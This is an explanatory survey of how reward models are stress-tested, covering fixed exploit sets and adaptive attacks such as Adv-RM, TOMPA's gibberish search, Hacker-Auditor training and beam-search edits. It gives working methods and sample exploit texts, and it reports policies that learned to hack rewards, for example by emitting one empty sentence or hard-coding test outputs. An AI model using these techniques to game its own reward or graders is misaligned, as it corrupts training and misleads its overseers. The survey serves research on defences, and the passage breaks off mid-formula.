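# Testing reward models with attacks tailored to each model and with exploits found on other models

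## Reward models, exploits and two ways of testing for them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how good people would find the answer. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use these scores in place of human judges because people could not rate every answer generated during training.

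Because a reward model's score is only an estimate, some bad answers receive high scores, and a process that selects for high scores tends to find them. Researchers call this reward hacking. To test how prone a reward model is to it, they either have the model score a fixed set of known bad answers or run a new automated search for bad answers that this particular model scores highly. The first method takes much less work, and much recent work bears on how far it can replace the second.

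In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the general case for reward models. They proposed to separate learning what to achieve, which is the reward model's part, from learning how to achieve it. They assumed that for many tasks people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it. The separation also lets developers examine the objective apart from the behaviour it later produces. Leike and colleagues called the gaming of a flawed reward model "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

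### Training on preference pairs

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer an annotator preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from a public dataset called PRISM in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One language model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Developers collect these comparisons because people often find it far easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

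The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. $R_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88.

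Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. A pair adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged if its two answers score the same, 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two points.

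The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding five points to every score leaves it unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and the scores of two separately trained reward models do not share a scale. The loss also directly constrains the network only on the answers in $D$. The score of an answer unlike any that annotators compared depends on how the network generalises.

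### Training a policy against the score

The language model that developers then train to produce high-scoring answers is the policy, written $\pi_\phi$, with $\phi$ for its own weights. It usually starts as a copy of a model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ that has already learned from human-written example answers (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). The training objective is

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

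where $P$ is the collection of training prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. To compute it, one takes answers from the policy, asks how many times more probable each has become than it was under $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

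The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, the policy may drift far from the starting model and raise its score through the reward model's weaknesses instead of through better answers. But the penalty does nothing to correct a wrong score. This is visible in the objective's exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

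$Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores. This multiplier is the same whether or not the higher-scoring answer is actually better.

Developers also use reward models without training the policy further. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model generates $N$ answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger $N$ raises the chance of including a good answer, but also a bad one that the reward model overrates.

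### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is an answer, or a feature of answers, that a reward model scores highly although a trusted judgement rates it poor. The trusted judgement is the reference judgement. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, put the definition in terms of two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to one prompt:

$$R_\theta(x,y_1) > R_\theta(x,y_2) \quad\text{while}\quad R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2)$$

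$R_{\text{gold}}$ is the reference judgement. The reward model ranks the two answers one way and the reference ranks them the other way.

An invented example shows why both inequalities are necessary. Suppose the prompt asks for the boiling point of water on the summit of Mount Everest. Answer A is "About 70 °C, because the air pressure there is roughly a third of that at sea level." Answer B is "Great question! Physicists have confirmed many times that water boils at exactly 100 °C at every altitude." A knowledgeable person grades both answers out of ten, and two reward models, P and Q, score them.

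| Answer | Reference judgement (0–10) | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: about 70 °C | 9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B: exactly 100 °C everywhere | 1 | 3.1 | −0.8 |

B is an exploit against P because P scores it high even though its reference grade is low. Identifying it requires both the score and the grade. P scores B 1.9 points above A, but it could also do so if B were the better answer. A method that collects high-scoring answers without judging them will therefore include cases where the reward model is right along with cases where it is wrong. The reference grade shows that B is a bad answer, but bad answers are easy to produce and many are not exploits. B itself is not an exploit against Q, which correctly gives it a low score.

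We can use the rule for the policy's odds to calculate how P's mistake would affect the policy. With $\beta = 0.5$, ideal training multiplies the odds of B against A by $\exp(1.9/0.5)$, or about 45. A policy that gave A fifty times as often as B before training would give the two almost equally often afterward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 180 million.

The reference judgement takes several forms. Bukharin and colleagues use human annotators, strong language models acting as judges and, in simulations, a second reward model whose scores are treated as the truth. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, rely mostly on existing dataset labels, so an edited version of a rejected answer should not outscore the chosen one. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the scorer is a language model that applies a written list of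 criteria. An attack counts as successful only if it earns full reward and an independent judge then confirms a defect that substantially lowers the answer's quality.

Each choice can fail. The confident tone that misled the reward model may also mislead a judge model, in which case the exploit is not counted. Bukharin and colleagues warn that judge models may underestimate an attack's success for this reason. Existing labels describe the unedited answer, so they hold only if the edits do not repair it. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, small errors in either scorer can satisfy both inequalities by chance, so some studies also require the exploit to be clearly bad.

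### A fixed exploit set and a per-model search

A fixed exploit set is a reusable collection of answers with known defects, usually paired with sound answers to the same prompts. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of "gold" and "hacked" answers. It covers 13 patterns of fault in five groups: fake or unsupported authority, broken reasoning, excessive agreement with the user, answers to a different question, and polish that hides errors. An older benchmark supplied 419 of the pairs. For the other 784, which cover law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and gold answers. A language model then rewrote each gold answer to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The hacked answers are on average only 1 per cent longer than the gold ones,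 so a reward model that merely favours length gains or loses little on them.

Scoring a reward model on such a set requires no search. The tester runs the model on both answers of every pair and reports the gold-preference rate, the share of pairs in which the gold answer scores strictly higher. For RewardHackBench that means 2,406 scores per model, which takes very little computing. Every model scores the same inputs, so results are repeatable and two models' rates can be compared directly, although their raw scores cannot. Random scoring would give a rate of about 50 per cent, and a rate well below that on some pattern suggests that the model systematically prefers the fault. PreferenceHack, from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), uses the same paired design, with six sections of 920 test examples, each built around known biases.

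Testing with a fixed set of exploits shows only whether a reward model has those known faults. A model with a perfect score may still have faults that the set doesn't cover.

A per-model search uses an automated procedure, often a language model in training, to look for exploits in a particular reward model. The procedure writes candidate answers, submits them to the reward model, and uses the scores to change how it writes the next batch, repeating this many times. The tester then uses a reference judgement to separate exploits from answers that score well on merit, and reports an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion for a successful exploit. In computer security, this is called an adaptive attack, one that the attacker fits to the particular target and its defences.

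Searches for exploits differ in how much access to the reward model they need. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward models that grade each step of a piece of reasoning, sets out three levels. Ready-made edits to an answer require no access, reinforcement learning requires only the model's scores, and gradient methods require the network's internal weights to compute how each small change to the input would change the score. The attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) also needs only scores, and it looks for text that any reader would recognise as nonsense.

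The search takes a lot of compute, and the tester has to repeat it for each new model. Bukharin and colleagues report that training one attacker took about 12 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, as long as their ordinary policy training. Each search also produces its own set of answers, so two reward models tested this way are tested on different answers.

An attack tailored to one reward model tests whether anyone can find faults in that model. A confirmed exploit proves that a fault exists, but an unsuccessful search shows only that this method, with this budget, did not find one. Tamber and colleagues caution that a small budget can make a model look misleadingly strong. Still, whether faults can be found is the more pressing question for a developer about to train a policy, because RLHF is itself a long search against one reward model. Tamber and colleagues accordingly describe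 the policy as an adaptive adversary. In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested that developers train agents specifically to discover a reward model's weaknesses, have the user review what they find, and add the failures to the training data.

### Why ordinary accuracy is not enough

Developers most often evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of held-out preference pairs on which its scores agree with the recorded preference. The gold-preference rate is calculated the same way, but on pairs chosen differently. In an ordinary test set, most pairs compare two plausible answers that differ in many ways at once. A given fault may appear in few or none of these pairs, and where it does appear, the model may still rank the pair correctly for some other reason. A model can therefore have high accuracy despite any particular known fault.

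Test-set accuracy is an even weaker guide to faults that a search could find. Suppose a reward model badly overrates a type of answer that the starting policy produces once in 100,000 attempts. A test set of a few thousand pairs will probably contain no instance of it, yet training can make that type common. Liu, Shi and Sun describe this as a shift from the answers on which the reward model learned to the answers that the optimised policy produces, where good predictions on the first distribution don't guarantee good predictions on the second. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that benchmark accuracy may mislead for the same reason, because the reward model scores only the current policy's answers during RLHF, and a benchmark's answers are very different. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality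 of the resulting policy, but also finds that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to quite different policies.

### Transfer across prompts and transfer across models

Papers on this subject use the word "transfer" in different senses. Transfer across prompts means that a trick found on some questions also works on new questions put to the same reward model. Tiwari and colleagues use the word this way when they optimise a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) on one year's problems from a mathematics competition and then try it on the next year's. Transfer across models, which Bukharin and colleagues call attack transferability, means that an exploit found on one reward model also works, unchanged, on another. Tamber and colleagues use "robustness transfer" to describe whether training a model to withstand one type of attack also protects it against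 other types.

Success in one of the first two senses implies nothing about the other. Suppose that opening a response with "Great question!" raises P's score on every prompt tried. This exploit transfers across prompts, but it may not raise Q's score, perhaps because Q's training data contained many flattering answers that annotators had rejected. The exploit matters a great deal to anyone training a policy against P, since the policy can learn it once and use it everywhere. Its success on P gives Q's developers no reason for concern until someone tries it on Q.

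A fixed exploit set depends on exploits transferring across models, because people wrote them, or found them on earlier reward models, before the model under test existed. A poor result shows that the new model has some of those old faults. The more weaknesses different reward models share, the more a good result reassures us about undiscovered faults.

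## Training an attacker by reinforcement learning against one reward model

A search that rewards only a high score will find good answers as well as exploits, so finding exploits in particular requires steering the search away from good answers. Human judges cannot grade every attempt, so an automated attacker needs a cheaper substitute for them. The faults the search can find depend largely on that substitute.

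### Adv-RM and its second reward model

Bukharin and colleagues use another reward model as the substitute. In their method, Adv-RM, the attacker tries to fool a target reward model, $R_1$, and a low score from a second reward model, $R_2$, is treated as a sign that an answer is bad. They rescale both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

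The method relies on a known property of separately trained reward models, which tend to agree on familiar kinds of answers and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar answers are also more often bad. The simplest attack would reward any disagreement between $R_1$ and $R_2$, but the attacker could then settle on answers that both models rate highly, where the only dispute is how highly. Bukharin and colleagues use this reward instead:

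$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the starting model's ordinary answers to prompt $x$. When $R_1$ scores an answer above this threshold, the attacker's reward increases with $R_1$ and decreases with $R_2$. The weight $\lambda$, which Bukharin and colleagues tried at 8, 10 and 12, makes lowering $R_2$ count far more than raising $R_1$. Below the threshold, the reward ignores $R_2$, and the constant $C$ is a deduction large enough to discourage such answers. (The paper's appendix lists $C$ as −25, which discourages them only if it means a deduction of 25 points.) The reward there still includes $R_1$, so it rises as the attacker's answers get closer to the threshold.

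Three invented answers show what the weight and the threshold prevent. The table takes $T(x)=0$, $\lambda=10$ and a deduction of 25.

| Invented answer | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Full reward | With $\lambda=1$ | Without the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense that fools only the target | 1 | −2 | 21 | 3 | 21 |
| Good answer that the target overrates | 5 | 1 | −5 | 4 | −5 |
| Rubbish that fools neither model | −1 | −3 | −26 | −26 | 29 |

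Under the full reward, the attacker gets the most reward for the exploit, the nonsense that fools the target. With equal weights, it gets more for the good answer than for the exploit, because a gap between two favourable scores counts as much as a gap between a favourable and an unfavourable one. Without the threshold, it gets the most for the rubbish, because a very low $R_2$ score outweighs everything else.

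Bukharin and colleagues train the attacker by having it write four answers to each prompt. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three and makes answers that beat that average more likely. Training produces a large pool of answers, including many from early on, when the attacker had learned little. A filter keeps an answer only if $R_1$ exceeds $T(x)$ and $R_1-\lambda R_2$ has a z-score above 1.96, meaning it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's answers. If those values follow a bell curve, about one in forty of the starting model's answers would exceed that level by chance.

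Bukharin and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to see what each contributes. The complete attack succeeded 92.9 per cent of the time. The rate was 73.3 per cent without the filter, 16.4 per cent with equal weights and zero without the threshold. They do not say whether they removed the parts one at a time or cumulatively, so the drops may not measure each part's separate effect. The zero fits the invented example, since an attacker without a threshold can do best by writing answers that do not fool the reward model.

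The second reward model helps identify bad answers only when it disagrees strongly with the first, which is another reason for the strict filter. In a simulation, Bukharin and colleagues compared the disagreement measure $R_1-\lambda R_2$ with the scores of a trusted "gold" reward model. The correlation was −0.05 among the starting model's ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacker's answers.

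### What Adv-RM found

In the simulation, Bukharin and colleagues used NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold judgement and relabelled a public preference dataset with it. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models, $R_1$ and $R_2$, on the new labels, using different random seeds for the data order. Under their strict criterion, an attack succeeded only if the target scored the answer above the average for the starting model's answers while the gold score fell more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average.

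By that standard, Adv-RM succeeded on 92.9 per cent of the training prompts and on all 128 test prompts. It made four attempts at each prompt, and the procedure selected the one with the greatest disagreement without consulting the gold model. Two other methods never met the strict criterion: TextFooler, an older method that swaps words for synonyms, and a method that rewrites answers in styles such as biblical prose. Plain over-optimisation, in which an ordinary policy is trained against the target for three times the length of training that gives the best results, succeeded on 1.3 per cent of test prompts.

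Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark. They had no gold model for this test, so they used four human annotators and two language-model judges. The annotators compared pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them, and could call a pair equal. An attack succeeded if the target model gave the higher score to the answer that the judge thought worse, a looser standard than the one in the simulation.

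| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Over-optimisation, human judges | TextFooler, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% | 18% |

The annotators graded about 50 samples per method, which is too few to distinguish 83 from 79 per cent, but the gap between Adv-RM and the alternatives is far too large to be due to chance. The results also depend heavily on the judge. On the 70-billion-parameter model, people confirmed 83 per cent of the attacks and Llama 405B only 24 per cent, so a tester who relied on Llama 405B alone would have thought this model by far the most robust of the three.

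Each target had its own weakness. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one to answers without punctuation. A person would be unlikely to list any of these three faults in advance, and Bukharin and colleagues found that the attacks transferred weakly or not at all to other reward models.

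Plain over-optimisation performed poorly for Bukharin and colleagues, who ran it for 240 steps on the real reward models. In the simulation, they observed that over-optimised policies often still wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. These results may not generalise, because other reward models fail much sooner. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on competition mathematics with no adversarial goal, using the scores of two process reward models, which grade each step of a solution. Against Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the policy never solved more than 3 to 4 per cent of the problems. Against Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

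The exploits were different here too. The Skywork model rewarded elaborate but faulty reasoning. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so style accounted for 43 per cent of the gain. The policy trained against the Qwen model, which looks for the first wrong step, ended up answering every time with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which contains no mathematics and so no error. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that with enough training even an 8-billion-parameter policy finds patterns that fool much stronger judge models, including GPT-4.1. The strength of plain optimisation as an attack therefore varies widely between targets.

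Training the attacker takes as much compute as ordinary policy training. Bukharin and colleagues also retrain the reward model on the exploits and attack it again. With two such rounds, the whole procedure takes 672 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100s, three times the 224 that conventional RLHF takes in the same set-up. A tester who only wants to know whether a reward model has faults can stop after training the first attacker, which takes 192 GPU-hours.

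### TOMPA and the search outside natural language

TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack), by Zhang and colleagues, uses only the target reward model's scores and doesn't require a second reward model. It avoids good answers by making them practically impossible to write.

A language model produces text as a sequence of numbers, each standing for one token in a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer turns the numbers into text. TOMPA inserts a step between the two:

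1. The attacker, an ordinary chat model, writes an answer as a sequence of token numbers.
2. A fixed mapping replaces each number with another, or has a different tokenizer read it.
3. The target's tokenizer decodes the result, which is now a jumble of fragments.
4. The target scores the jumble as an answer to the original prompt.
5. The training algorithm makes the attacker's original number sequences more likely or less likely according to that score.

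Zhang and colleagues tried two mappings. Under the identity mapping, the token numbers stay the same, but the attacker and the target use different tokenizers. A number that stands for a common English word in the attacker's vocabulary may stand for a piece of code in the target's. Under random permutation, both use the same tokenizer, and a shuffled list, drawn once before training, swaps every ordinary token for another. Both mappings stay fixed during the attack, so the attacker can learn by trial and error which of its sequences become text that the target scores highly.

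The mapping helps because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the attacker already sometimes writes. A chat model almost never writes gibberish on its own, but the mapping makes every attempt gibberish, so the search explores it from the start. Zhang and colleagues also remove the KL penalty, which would otherwise keep the attacker near its starting point. For each prompt, the attacker writes eight answers, and the algorithm favours those that score above the group's average.

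They trained the attacker on 10,000 prompts from real user conversations and tested it on 100 others, with eight answers to each. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a successor to the benchmark on which Adv-RM's targets had done well. The other target was a version of it built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. An attack succeeded if the target scored its text higher than an answer to the same prompt from GPT-5, a strong OpenAI model from 2025.

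| Text scored | Llama version: mean score | Llama version: share above GPT-5 | Qwen version: mean score | Qwen version: share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack, identity mapping | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack, random permutation | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The row for random tokens shows that these reward models give random strings low scores, so they do not overrate all strange text. The attacker's permuted answers did no better before training, averaging −18.15 on the Llama version and beating GPT-5 about 1 per cent of the time. Only particular kinds of gibberish score highly, and the attacker had to search for them.

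On the Llama version, one attack text mixed scraps of several languages with many repetitions of a reserved token that has no meaning in ordinary text. Another, submitted as a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule". It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story. The texts that worked on the Qwen version included "assertNotNull", "LoginPage" and bits of markup among fragments of other languages. Zhang and colleagues also changed the attacker and the mapping between experiments, so the reward models do not account for all of these differences. The two mappings led to different patterns even on the same target. A single reward model evidently overrates many separate kinds of gibberish, and which kind a search finds depends on where it starts.

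Some of these exploits also depend on the length of the text. Zhang and colleagues cut the identity-mapping texts for the Llama version to various lengths and scored the pieces. At every length they tested up to 1,792 tokens, the average score was lower than that of the GPT-5 answers. The average then jumped from about 7 at 1,792 tokens to over 30 at the full 2,048. The attacker had trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens and found an exploit that works at roughly that length. A fixed exploit set that included only the first page of such a text would therefore miss the exploit.

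### Faults that each search misses

Adv-RM can't find a fault that its two reward models share. Suppose both models give a flattering but false answer a score of 3. With $\lambda=10$ the attacker's reward is $3-30=-27$, lower than for the rubbish in the earlier example, so training drives the attacker away from the exploit. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The problem is most severe in their simulation, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ learned from the same labels and any bias in those labels would tend to reach both. It may also have affected the human-judged results, though three targets are too few to be sure. The attack did best against the Skywork model, where $R_2$ came from a different developer, and less well against the two NVIDIA models, where $R_2$ was also NVIDIA's.

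Adv-RM's filter keeps only answers on which $R_1-\lambda R_2$ is extreme. Because the values of $\lambda$ are so large, these answers nearly always score low on $R_2$. Anyone who reuses Adv-RM's exploits therefore gets answers that, almost by construction, fail to fool at least one other reward model.

TOMPA does not miss such exploits, because it does not use a second model to filter them out. But the exploits it finds may be less relevant to RLHF, which normally penalises the policy for moving away from its starting model, and the starting model almost never writes gibberish. On the Llama version, the permutation attack scores about 26 points higher than GPT-5. By a rough calculation, with a penalty constant $\beta$ of 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring text by $\exp(263)$, or about $10^{114}$. But a text with fifty tokens that are each a million times less likely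 than a normal continuation starts at odds of $10^{-300}$, so the policy would still practically never write it. With $\beta=0.01$, the multiplier is about $10^{1142}$ and the penalty no longer rules the text out. Even then, the policy would have to happen to write similar text before training could reinforce it.

TOMPA's results are therefore strong evidence that a top-ranked reward model can be badly wrong, but weaker evidence about what will go wrong in a normal training run. They matter more where developers use a very small penalty or none, or where outsiders can submit any text for scoring. Adv-RM's attacker writes through an ordinary chat model with no scrambling, which keeps its exploits closer to what a policy might produce. Zhang and colleagues describe Adv-RM's exploits as readable natural language, but Bukharin and colleagues found gibberish inside long answers, so readable and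 unreadable exploits are not sharply distinct.

The headline success rates of the two attacks cannot be compared directly. Adv-RM's human-judged rate counts pairs that the target reward model ranks in the wrong order, while TOMPA's counts texts that score higher than a strong model's answer. Zhang and colleagues also did not need to grade the quality of each text, because the mapping leaves little doubt about it.

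### Attackers that train alongside a detector

Both methods aim at something that stands still. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train the attacker, which they call the Hacker, together with a detector called the Auditor. The reward model itself stays frozen. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations for an answer and outputs $A$, its estimate of the probability that the answer is genuinely good and not an exploit. The Hacker's reward is

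$$R_\theta(x,y)+\lambda_A\log A(x,y)$$

minus a KL penalty that keeps its language plausible. With the weight $\lambda_A=0.5$ that Beigi and colleagues use, an answer that the Auditor thinks 90 per cent likely to be genuine loses 0.05 points, and one that it thinks 1 per cent likely loses 2.3. The Hacker thus has to find answers that score highly and also look sound from inside the reward model.

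The yield of verified exploits was 0.71 with the logarithm, 0.63 when the deduction grew only in proportion to $1-A$, and 0.44 when Beigi and colleagues multiplied the score by a power of $A$. They attribute the last result to ordinary good answers, which have both a high score and a high $A$, so the attacker can earn a high reward by producing them. The same problem affects all three versions to some degree, since each still rewards good answers. Adv-RM uses $R_2$ to avoid rewarding them, but it therefore misses shared faults.

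Beigi and colleagues balance the training so that neither the Hacker nor the Auditor dominates. For the first 200 steps, they update the Auditor once for every five Hacker updates. After that, they update it only while the Hacker is evading it. The Auditor also trains on up to 1,000 old exploits that it had missed, so the Hacker cannot succeed by going back to one of them. This gives the Hacker an incentive to keep changing its methods. Adv-RM's attacker has no such incentive once it finds an exploit that works, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the exploits it found are not very diverse.

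The search can also turn up faults that nobody was looking for. A Hacker trained only to game programming tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs, gave in to users' mistaken objections in 58.7 per cent of cases on a separate sycophancy test, up from 36.2 per cent before training. Training only on sycophancy raised the rate of test-gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. These figures measure how the attacker's behaviour spreads from one task to another, not whether its exploits would work on a second reward model.

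Beigi and colleagues argue that Adv-RM is weakest on faults such as sycophancy, because both of its reward models inherit them from the same training data. Their evidence is indirect. After they retrained a reward model on the Hacker's answers, a policy then trained against it was sycophantic in 43.1 per cent of cases, compared with 47.6 per cent after Adv-RM. The difference is small, but its direction held for all three language models they tried. Their attack needs more access than the others, because the Auditor must read the reward model's activations. The work took about 72 hours on eight A40 processors.

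When correct solutions exist, the quality of an attacker's outputs can be checked more directly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) starts from correct solutions to mathematics problems and trains a generator to introduce a wrong step that a process reward model will accept. The reward model is trained alongside it to detect such steps. An algorithm compares the numbers, named entities and order of operations in each altered step with those in the reference solution. The generator receives +1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for one that it detects, and −1 if the step is still correct. This penalty for correct steps requires no second reward model, but it is available only for tasks with a reference solution and is only as reliable as the comparison.

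The generator's errors became subtler as the reward model improved. On a problem about rolling a die, its early solutions miscounted the odd faces, while later ones took a plain average of probabilities when the problem required a weighted one. The trained reward model still accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as ones that used the alternating series test on a series that does not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator had difficulty producing such mistakes, which would have given the reward model little chance to learn to catch them.

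## Searching one reward model by editing text, steering generation and proposing biases

Adv-RM and TOMPA both use most of their compute to train an attacker. A tester can avoid this by searching for high-scoring bad answers directly. The tester can edit an answer that people rejected until its score rises, or use the reward model's score to help choose each word as an ordinary language model writes. A tester can also ask a language model to guess, in plain English, which features the reward model overrates, and then check each guess.

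### Editing a rejected answer

Tamber and colleagues take prompts from RewardBench 2 that come with one chosen answer and three rejected ones. They drop any prompt on which at least one of the models under test already scores a rejected answer above the chosen one, then draw 100 of the remaining prompts, which gives 300 rejected answers to attack. An attack succeeds if the edited answer outscores the chosen answer to the same prompt, so the tester can check success without a judge or a second reward model.

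The method is a beam search, which keeps 16 partly edited versions of the answer (the beams). At each step, the search makes 16 variants of each beam and scores all 256. The 16 highest-scoring texts become the next beams. Up to eight of them may be beams from the previous step, so a round of unhelpful edits does not lose earlier progress. The search stops when a version outscores the chosen answer, or after 512 steps. A search that runs all 512 steps makes about 131,000 calls to the reward model for a single answer.

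Tamber and colleagues tried three sources of edits. The crudest inserts, deletes or swaps characters at random, and duplicates, deletes or swaps words. A second, HotFlip, uses the reward model's weights to estimate which token swaps would raise the score:

$$R_\theta(\text{text with } v)-R_\theta(\text{text with } w)\;\approx\;(e_v-e_w)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_w}R_\theta$$

Here $w$ is the current token at some position, $v$ is a possible replacement, and $e_w$ and $e_v$ are their embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent tokens. The gradient $\nabla_{e_w}R_\theta$ describes how the score responds to a small change in $e_w$. One backward pass through the network gives this gradient at every position, so estimates for the entire vocabulary take little compute. These estimates are rough because replacing a token is not a small change, so the search still computes each variant's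 actual score before keeping it.

The remaining source is a masked language model, a network trained to fill gaps in text. It hides a word and proposes others that fit the context, without using any information about the reward model. The following results are against an undefended reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Source of edits | Access to the reward model | Success rate | Average steps |
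|---|---|---|---|
| Random string changes | Scores | 93.3% | 97.9 |
| HotFlip | Scores and weights | 95.3% | 93.8 |
| Masked language model | Scores | 99.3% | 48.6 |

The averages count a failed search as 512 steps. Access to the weights hardly helped here, and the masked language model needed about half as many steps as HotFlip. Keeping the weights secret would therefore have given little protection against this search.

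The 99.3 per cent may be somewhat too high, because a word that fits the context can also improve the answer. In one of Tamber and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks how to build a program that generates racial slurs. The chosen answer refuses, and the rejected one gives eight steps. The attack changed only the text from step 6 onward and succeeded after 195 masked-model swaps. But the new ending says, in broken English, that the guide is for discussion only and that generating racist content is illegal. Part of the gain in score may be a reasonable response to those words, even though the first five steps remained.

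The HotFlip search on one of these 3-billion-parameter models took about 24 hours on a single H100 processor. Training an Adv-RM attacker took far more processor time, but on older hardware and against a larger reward model.

### One string for many solutions

The beam search produces a separate text for every answer. Tiwari and colleagues looked for a single string of tokens that would raise the scores of many faulty solutions at once. Their targets were process reward models. They took a batch $B$ of mathematics questions $q$ with flawed solutions $\tau$, and searched for a string $p$ of $k$ tokens that maximises

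$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in B}R(q,\tau\oplus p)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}H(p_i)$$

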